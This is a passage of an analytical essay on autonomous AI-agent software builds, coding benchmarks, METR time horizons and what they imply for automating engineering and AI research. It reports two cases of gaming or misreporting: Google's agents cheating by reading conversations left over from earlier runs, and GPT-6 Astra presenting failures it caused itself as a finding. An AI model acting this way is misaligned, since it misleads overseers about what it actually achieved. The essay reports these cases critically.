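Hu defines autonomous development as a process in which people supply only high-level requirements. Whether a build meets this definition depends on which point is counted as its start.

Goldman reported the claim by Cursor's chief executive that the agents building its browser had run for a week "without any human intervention". Lin's account supports this for that week, but people had redesigned the harness and rewritten the instructions beforehand. They changed the instructions again for a later run, which, according to Lin, had a list of libraries that the agents must not use. He also credits the agents with the "vast majority" of the commits, so people may have made some.

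Google's operating system is a similar case. Google reports that the agents worked from a single prompt with no further guidance or corrections. But the first time they produced a complete system, they had cheated by reading conversations from past runs that the team had forgotten to delete. The team then added safeguards against cheating and started a new run, which produced the announced result. Even if nobody helped the agents during that run, it could still have benefited from what people had learned from the earlier ones.

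Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues call Google's single-prompt claim misleading because Google also mentions a prompt of "many thousands of lines". That phrase seems to refer to the standing instructions for seven types of agent, not to the request to build an operating system. If so, the request may well have been short, and the instructions could be reused for other projects. Google says the same team of agents also built a photo editor and a messaging app. Rabanser and colleagues' other objections are stronger. Google did not define human intervention, report how many attempts it made, or say whether anyone restarted or approved anything by hand. It also had not released the code or logs that would let outsiders check.

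The number of attempts matters even if nobody intervenes during a run. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A team that announces only a successful attempt can truthfully call it unaided, but a customer who runs the same system once would have a 20% chance of success.

People can also step in between phases. In the Genesis compiler build, the agents worked without direction within each phase, but operators had to start the second one, which they did after 24 hours. The second phase accounted for 81% of the elapsed time and 69% of the cost.

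### The main builds compared

Costs in this table are model charges only, and the last column gives the best check by someone other than the builder.

| Build | Agents | Elapsed time | Cost | Size | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | About 100,000 lines | Outsiders compiled SQLite, which was correct but very slow; their x86 kernel build failed at linking |
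| Cursor's browser | About 2,000 at peak | About a week for the longest run | Not disclosed | 1 to 3 million lines, depending on the count | embedding-shapes found no working version in 100 commits; Willison later ran a repaired one |
| One-agent browser | 1, guided by a person | 3 days | Not disclosed | 20,000 lines | Willison ran it on his blog, with one image missing |
| Genesis compiler | Up to 29 sessions at once | 123 hours | $44.38 | 219,676 lines of Rust | None reported; its developers ran public test suites |
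| Google's operating system | 93 subagents | 12 hours | $916.92 | Not disclosed | None; no code released at the time |
| JavaScript port of JustHTML | 1 | About 4 hours | $29.41 | 9,000 lines | None reported; the agent ran a public test suite |
| MirrorCode's gotree | 1 | 14 hours | $251 | Original has about 16,000 lines | Epoch AI graded it partly on hidden tests; the best rebuilds passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests |
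| Longest MirrorCode run | 1 | 19 days | $2,600 | Not disclosed | Same kind of grading; probably incomplete |

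## Whether the results carry over to ordinary software engineering

Carlini's agents had a published standard for C, ready-made test suites, and GCC to compare their compiler with. They started with an empty repository, no customers depended on the compiler, and no human colleagues were changing the same code. A programmer at a company usually has less guidance, typically a paragraph about what someone wants, and works on a product with years of existing code, customers who will notice mistakes, and colleagues changing other parts of it.

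The showcase builds have five advantages that ordinary work often lacks: a fixed specification, an easy way to check whether the output is correct, an empty repository, no users and no colleagues. Several experiments have removed one or more of these advantages.

### Changing a system that already exists

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 large changes to 29 open-source systems, which average 2.4 million lines of code. Each task starts from an enhancement proposal, a document in which a project's contributors describe a planned feature and its general design before anyone writes the code. One proposal was to replace the parser in CPython, the standard version of Python. The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the developers' own solutions changed an average of about 5,500 lines in 65 files. Some tests check the new feature through the system's public interfaces,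 so an agent can organise its code differently from the developers. Others check that existing features still work.

Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 14 of the 100 tasks, and the average across 28 combinations of model and harness was 3.4%. Strict grading explains only part of the low scores, because Opus 5 in Claude Code finished 26.3% of the separately graded parts of the proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than those tested here, so the best current score is probably higher.

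Forty-eight of the tasks involve compilers and other programming-language software, the kind that Carlini's agents built from scratch, so the subject matter does not explain the low scores. Codebase size alone does not explain them either. Leading models fix most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose projects average about 254,000 lines, although the average fix changes 38 lines in two or three files.

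A large feature requires changes in many parts of a program. For example, an agent might add a new column type to a database by changing the code that reads queries and the code that stores rows. The feature works in a quick trial, but the agent never opened the code for the backup program, which silently leaves the new columns out. Peng and colleagues found that this kind of omission was the most common cause of failure. Depending on the model and harness, agents edited between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the developers had changed. A different design can require changes to different files, but most of these attempts also failed the tests.

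The agents had six hours per task, but Opus 5 in Claude Code used only 58 minutes on average, at a cost of about $15. LoLBench therefore shows what an agent delivers when it can decide when to stop. A harness that repeatedly told the agent to look for missed files might get better results from the same model.

### Working out what to build

Peng and colleagues then gave three agents the same tasks, but added a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of the functions that other code would call.

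| Model and harness | Tasks completed from the proposal | Tasks completed with the added guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

With the guidance, the cheap DeepSeek model, which cost 90 cents per task, completed about as many tasks as Opus 5 did without it. An ordinary specification would probably help less, because the list of files came from a finished solution. Some of the gain may also come from the agents learning the names that the tests use. Even with the guidance, the best agent failed two-thirds of the tasks, so vague instructions were only one of its difficulties.

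An agent can also ask what the user wants. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 480 projects in 12 programming languages. They took working open-source projects, wrote full requirements for each, and then removed details to produce three vaguer versions. The vaguest version of a file-parser task, for example, might not list the formats the parser has to read. The agent starts with an empty project and can ask a simulated user a limited number of questions. The simulated user answers only from a record of the missing requirements.

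Six models worked on these tasks in two harnesses. Agents did worse without the full requirements, and asking questions made up only part of the difference. Agents that uncovered more of the missing details did not always pass more tests. The main difficulty was remembering the answers and turning them into a coherent program. This suggests that a builder should settle the requirements first and save them in a file, as Huntley did before he started his loop.

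The simulated user is easier to work with than most customers because it has an answer to every relevant question and those answers never change. A real customer, however, can try an early version and point out problems that the agent did not ask about.

### Products that several people use at once

Clones of commercial web products are closer to ordinary business software than a compiler is. SWE-Marathon includes five, but Desai left their analysis to later work. In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) added 12 more, including clones of the appointment scheduler Calendly, the online shop builder Shopify and Google Docs. They published it at Mercor, which sells expert-made training data and evaluations to AI developers and so benefits if existing benchmarks look inadequate.

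The agent gets an empty folder and a detailed specification, but it never sees the tests. Half of the score comes from tests of the server, and the other half comes from a separate agent that uses the finished application in a browser. Eight models each built every product three times. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score at 74%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 73%, Grok 4.5 at 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 65%. The other four scored between 27% and 42%. The top scores are much higher than SWE-Marathon's best success rate of 30%, but unlike that rate, they include credit for partly finished products.

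A product can have a high average score and still be unfit for business. In 22 of the 24 Shopify clones, two customers who tried to buy the last item at the same moment both received a confirmation. The program checks the stock and then records the sale. If a second request arrives between those steps, the stock still shows one item, and the program sells it again. The fault does not appear when an agent tests the shop alone. The usual remedy is to make the check and the sale a single step that no other request can interrupt.

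Other faults were almost as common. Of the 24 Calendly clones, 18 offered appointments in the hour that is skipped when the clocks go forward. Users could open other people's private workspaces in 18 of the 24 clones of the design program Figma.

Across all the products, the agents passed 79% of the tests for login features, 50% of those for simultaneous requests and 43% of those for dates and times. Chauhan and colleagues also report much wider gaps within each product, such as 72% against 8% for Shopify. Those figures compare the agents' best and worst groups of tests, which guarantees a gap.

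Software that has never had users can have faults like these, but a builder can find them without real customers, for example by running a test that sends two purchases at the same moment. When Ma and colleagues gave agents the tests for a data table, nearly all the failures disappeared, so agents might also fix many of the clones' faults if they could run the grading tests.

Chauhan and colleagues argue that an existing codebase makes an agent's work easier, because it already contains decisions about time zones, duplicate records and error messages. This seems to conflict with the results on LoLBench, but the effect of existing code probably depends on the task. An agent adding a second type of appointment to a mature scheduler can reuse the existing rules for daylight saving, while one changing how the scheduler represents time has to find every place that relies on the old method.

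### Code that a colleague has to accept

In an ordinary company, code also has to satisfy the people who will maintain it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected many AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed these fixes alongside some of the original human ones, without knowing which were which.

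The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid fix, which METR found in only one of 27 issues. Test scores on such benchmarks therefore tend to overstate how much of the work a project would accept.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents worked on 18 real issues, and METR scored the results with both tests and manual review. METR wanted to explain why developers in one of its trials had worked more slowly when they used AI, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a measured time horizon of about an hour and many of the developers' tasks took about that long. METR suggested that the mismatch arose partly because it had measured the time horizon on work that a program can grade.

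Acceptance rates in live projects are also lower than benchmark scores. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an analysis of 456,000 pull requests, or changes submitted for review, that agents wrote in 61,000 repositories. Projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, compared with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. This is weaker evidence than METR's experiment. Projects also reject changes that people write, sometimes because nobody wants the feature, so the human acceptance rate would be a better comparison. Gorinova and colleagues work at Tessl, which sells tools for developing software with agents.

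Gorinova and colleagues also point out that the most accurate feedback arrives last. Tests and compilers respond within minutes, while reviews, failures in use and customer complaints can take days or weeks and are hard to trace to one change. If an agent completes a cycle every twenty minutes and a reviewer replies a day later, the agent has finished 72 more cycles, many of which may build on a choice that the reviewer rejects.

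Colleagues also keep changing the code, which is why Dex's team never merged his agent's six-hour cleanup.

### Tasks from working companies

Two recent tests remove several of these advantages. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from private codebases, which the company licensed from businesses including one with an events app that has more than 200,000 users. Specific Labs has a commercial interest in showing that private code is a harder test than public code.

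In one task, an agent has to repair a billing service that has stopped adding tax to invoices. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others need an outside service to calculate it from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax at all. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the outside service rejects an address, the program must report this and still issue the invoice. After a customer pays, the program must send the sale to the service for the tax return.

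Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each of the 10 tasks eight times, for 640 runs in all. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code succeeded in 38.8% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in Codex in 33.8%. With so few tasks, this difference means little. The standard error of the top score is about 5 percentage points if all 80 runs are independent, and about 15 if an agent always gets the same result on the same task.

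The models could not have memorised the private code, but the tasks also involve unusual business rules and several outside services, so the scores do not show which of these caused the failures. Performance has still improved from GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in 16.2% of its runs in the same harness, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's rate.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, which does not sell coding tools, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected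 the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

The models did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. No test suite would have caught this mistake, because the program ran exactly as configured.

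In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

This result partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Excluding tasks the models can already do makes the test understate how much of the job they can take over. Most of the test's tasks are also not software projects.

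### Large jobs that agents have done in live products

People who use the newest models on their own work often describe a much smaller gap. Latent Space's early testers called GPT-6 Astra one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers" after using more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. This opinion isn't backed by scores, but it can be consistent with the model's results on Real-SWE. The testers chose their own tasks and could ask for corrections, while Real-SWE gives an agent one brief request and grades the result.

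Cursor's migration of its own interface from Solid to React is stronger evidence, since it took place in the existing codebase of a commercial product with users. The agents still had two of the showcase projects' advantages, because the old interface served as a specification and Cursor's CI could check each change.

Reviewing the migration remained a problem. At 500 changed lines an hour, a person would need more than 900 hours to read its 459,000 added and removed lines. Most of a migration is repetitive, so reviewers can check samples, but they then depend on the tests for the rest. Lin did not say in the post whether Cursor later merged the migration.

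Cursor merged its agent's faster video renderer. The agent also added smooth zooming and panning that follow the cursor, so the job went beyond speeding up existing code. Lin works for a company that sells coding agents and chose which experiments to describe, so these successes do not show how often such jobs fail.

Claude's translation of Bun is similar, because a large test suite guided it too. OpenAI's Codex is a live product whose engineers now produce some very large changes with AI. But Epoch AI's analysis of Codex counts changes that contributors submitted and merged, so it is evidence about engineers working with AI, not unattended agents.

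Another reply to the sceptics is that agents can write the missing tests. For an old program with no tests, an agent can record the program's current behaviour and check that later changes preserve it. This works well for a translation, where the goal is to keep the existing behaviour, but a new feature has no existing behaviour to record. Egashira and colleagues also found that agents' own test suites have large gaps.

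Gorinova and colleagues describe a harness called NS2, designed to close these gaps. It requires the tests to run a minimum share of the code, and it uses mutation testing, which inserts faults to check whether the tests detect them. Other agents review the architecture and the tests every day. Gorinova and colleagues do not report how many faults this approach catches.

The strongest answer to the sceptics would be a new product that agents built mainly unattended and that customers then used for months, with a public record of its failures. None of the main builds has such a record. Cursor presented its browser as an experiment, and by Carlini's own account his compiler has too many limitations to replace GCC. The chardet library comes closer, because Blanchard released Claude's rewrite as the new version of an established package, but he directed the work himself. The renderer, Bun and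 chardet all began as working software that people had designed.

### Which ordinary work resembles the showcases

Ordinary software jobs differ in how much of the checking can be automated. The table lists some common ones, from most to least like the showcase builds.

| Job | What the agent can check against | What it cannot settle by checking |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program or replacing a framework | The old version and its tests | Which old mistakes to keep |
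| Making existing code faster | The old output and a timer | Whether the gain justifies more complicated code |
| Supporting a published file format | The standard, sample files and often a conformance suite | Which optional parts customers need |
| Building an internal copy of a familiar product | The product's visible behaviour | Permissions, simultaneous use and other things that a demonstration rarely shows |
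| Adding a large feature to an old system | Tests of the existing features | Where the feature belongs and what else it affects |
| Building a new product from a rough idea | Very little until someone tries it | What the product should do |

The amount of code a job involves is a poor guide to its place in this order. Cursor's migration changed hundreds of thousands of lines but belongs in the first row, while a fix to a billing service may need far fewer lines but depend on rules that only the company's accountants know.

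People can also make a job more like the showcases before handing it to an agent. For the tax task, the company could write down each rule and prepare a hundred sample invoices with the correct totals. An agent could then work unsupervised for hours on code that reproduces those totals. The accountants would still have to agree on the totals, which may take longer than writing the code.

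## What the builds say about automating engineering and AI research

Forecasters treat autonomous builds as early evidence that AI will take over software engineering and then AI research. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents already finish projects that would take a person weeks.
2. The size of the projects they can finish is growing quickly.
3. Agents will therefore come to do nearly all software engineering.
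4. Much of AI research is software work, so AI research will follow.

### Whether a weeks-long project is one long task

The compiler and the MirrorCode rebuilds would probably have taken a person weeks or more, although these estimates are mostly guesses. They may not have been long tasks in the sense that matters for forecasting. METR, whose time horizon is the usual measure of task length, counts a task as long only if people could not easily split it into independent pieces. By this standard, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Debugging a complex system is a typical long task, because each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

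A compiler falls between the two. An agent can often fix one failing test without knowing about the others, but a poor choice of intermediate representation affects everything built on it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suspects that most projects taking many person-months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

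Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. The builds give that doubt some support. Carlini had to work out how to divide the kernel problem, and Lin went through six designs before his agents could share a browser.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six attempts at each. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the time a person needs. If *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

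*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

METR (2026) calculates the horizon at another success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon is 10 hours when *β* = 1 but only 2.5 hours when *β* = 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which its average success rate was 50%, but its success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

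*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It projected that within a decade agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten.

### Why the best models outgrew METR's tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model solves about half the time. For recent models those tasks would be very long, and METR has few of them. The version of the task set that METR (2026) released in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of these, and the other 26 times were estimates.

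Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Carlini's compiler, a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, so there is little evidence of where its success would fall off. In May 2026 METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

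METR funded and helped develop MirrorCode, as Rein notes, but it did not solve the problem of finding longer tasks. METR staff have said this is because its tasks are less representative of the work in the existing set and because models had partly saturated it while it was still in development. Adding its tasks would also have changed what the horizon measures, since a model might appear to jump from hours to weeks merely because the new tasks came with a program to copy. Other long tasks are expensive to make, since someone has to pay skilled people to do them, and most jobs that take more than 16 hours are not self-contained.

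*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

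Forecasts are sensitive to small differences in the doubling time. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 5.6 doublings beyond a 40-hour week. Those doublings would take 20 months at 3.6 months each, but more than three years at the older rate of seven months each.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

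The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models had passed this easier range by early 2025, so it may have inflated the early trend more than the recent one.

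### How forecasters use the builds

Builds are useful to forecasters because METR has few tasks as large. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at year-end was 24 hours. By March, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, mainly because of Opus 4.6's score. Cotra also cited builds of a browser, the C compiler and a port of the game *SimCity*, and thought agents already had a horizon above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks.

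The November estimate falls between the two forecasts. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September, another 3.6-month doubling would bring the best models to about 80 hours by the end of December. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main engineer, drew a more cautious conclusion from the same kind of evidence. In an interview with Epoch AI before the benchmark's release, he said it would seem crazy for AI to rebuild the largest software projects in history. But he was very uncertain, because he had also seen AI reproduce a 16,000-line program and Carlini's agents write a compiler. He thought agents could work for many times the length of their context window because they could measure their progress against an exact specification. At the time, no model had rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Clark quotes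 the later finding that Opus 4.7 had done it. Pkl has about 61,000 lines, nearly four times as many as gotree, so the size of the programs agents can rebuild grew within months.

A forecaster also has to allow for selection, because people announce the builds that succeed. A model with a 12-hour horizon and *β* = 1 has about a 6% chance of completing a 200-hour task, so a company that tries 20 such projects has a 69% chance of at least one success. A single impressive build is therefore compatible with a horizon of hours. MirrorCode avoids most of this problem by reporting every attempt. Its high success rates suggest that selection explains less of the gap between builds and METR's horizons than how easy the builds are to check.

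That gap weakens the inference that agents can automate engineering because they can build larger projects. The time horizon implied by a compiler build can't simply replace METR's figure, which itself describes cleaner work than most jobs involve. METR also found that horizons grew at similar rates in other fields but started from very different levels, so a long horizon in software does not imply one elsewhere.

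### How agents do on real research tasks

OpenAI's internal figures are a more direct test because they cover work that researchers wanted done. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

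OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November follow-up, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. An intern that can do some jobs lasting days may still fail more than half of those lasting a few hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

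These rates are much lower than METR's measurements would suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon and *β* = 1 should succeed on 93% of three-hour tasks. Some of the gap may come from the tasks, because researchers can assign vague or impossible ones. Another possible reason is that not all of OpenAI's agents used its strongest model.

The results also varied by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. The fourth step of the argument depends on software being the part of research that AI will automate first, but here a core software job was among the hardest, perhaps because serving code has to be fast and correct inside a large existing system.

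*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue for a much slower forecast. Naam estimated METR time horizons for the companies' models from their scores on an index of many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam's other ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

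The 80% level probably exaggerates the difference. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible as written. An agent then has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With *β* = 1, this alone cuts its 80% horizon by 75%, but its 50% horizon by only 30%. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

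Naam also argues that the internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. But with *β* = 1, the rise in success rates from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length implies that the 50% horizon nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. Researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, in which case the true growth was faster. OpenAI's data therefore support a much lower horizon than METR's, but they don't clearly show much slower growth.

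### Why faster coding may not mean equally fast research

Even if agents could do all the coding, research would speed up only as far as its other parts allowed. If coding takes a share *c* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

When coding is half the work, making it ten times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.8, and making it instantaneous only doubles the speed. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, argues that work other than coding limits the gain, though he notes that colleagues disagree. One reason to disagree is that coding's share of the work is not fixed, since a researcher who can get code with almost no effort might try ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

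A build is evidence about *s*. Willison's port and the gotree rebuild suggest that *s* can be very large for code with an exact specification. They don't show how much of a researcher's time goes into such code, or how long the resulting experiments must wait for computing power. A rise in the number of experiments doesn't show this either. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but eWeek points out that they also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

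METR has tried to assess the overall effect on research at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress. Outsiders can't evaluate this estimate properly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

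### Whether agents can choose what to investigate

Sceptics also argue that research judgement is a separate skill, which building a compiler to a fixed goal does not test. Clark, however, concludes from such builds that agents can orient themselves in new environments, because an agent that rebuilds an unfamiliar program has to decide what to try, observe the result and revise its picture of how the program works. This resembles experimental science, but the agent can check each guess against a reference program and get an exact result in seconds, almost for free. Researchers get noisy results from experiments that can take days and cost a great deal, so they have to choose their experiments more carefully.

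METR's November tests support the sceptics. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Someone designing a new evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, and no quick test shows whether the choice was good. Developers train models by rewarding success that a program can check, and checking is easy for code and mathematics but hard for the choice of a research direction. Autonomous builds don't show whether agents can make such choices well, because a person chose what to build in all the main ones.
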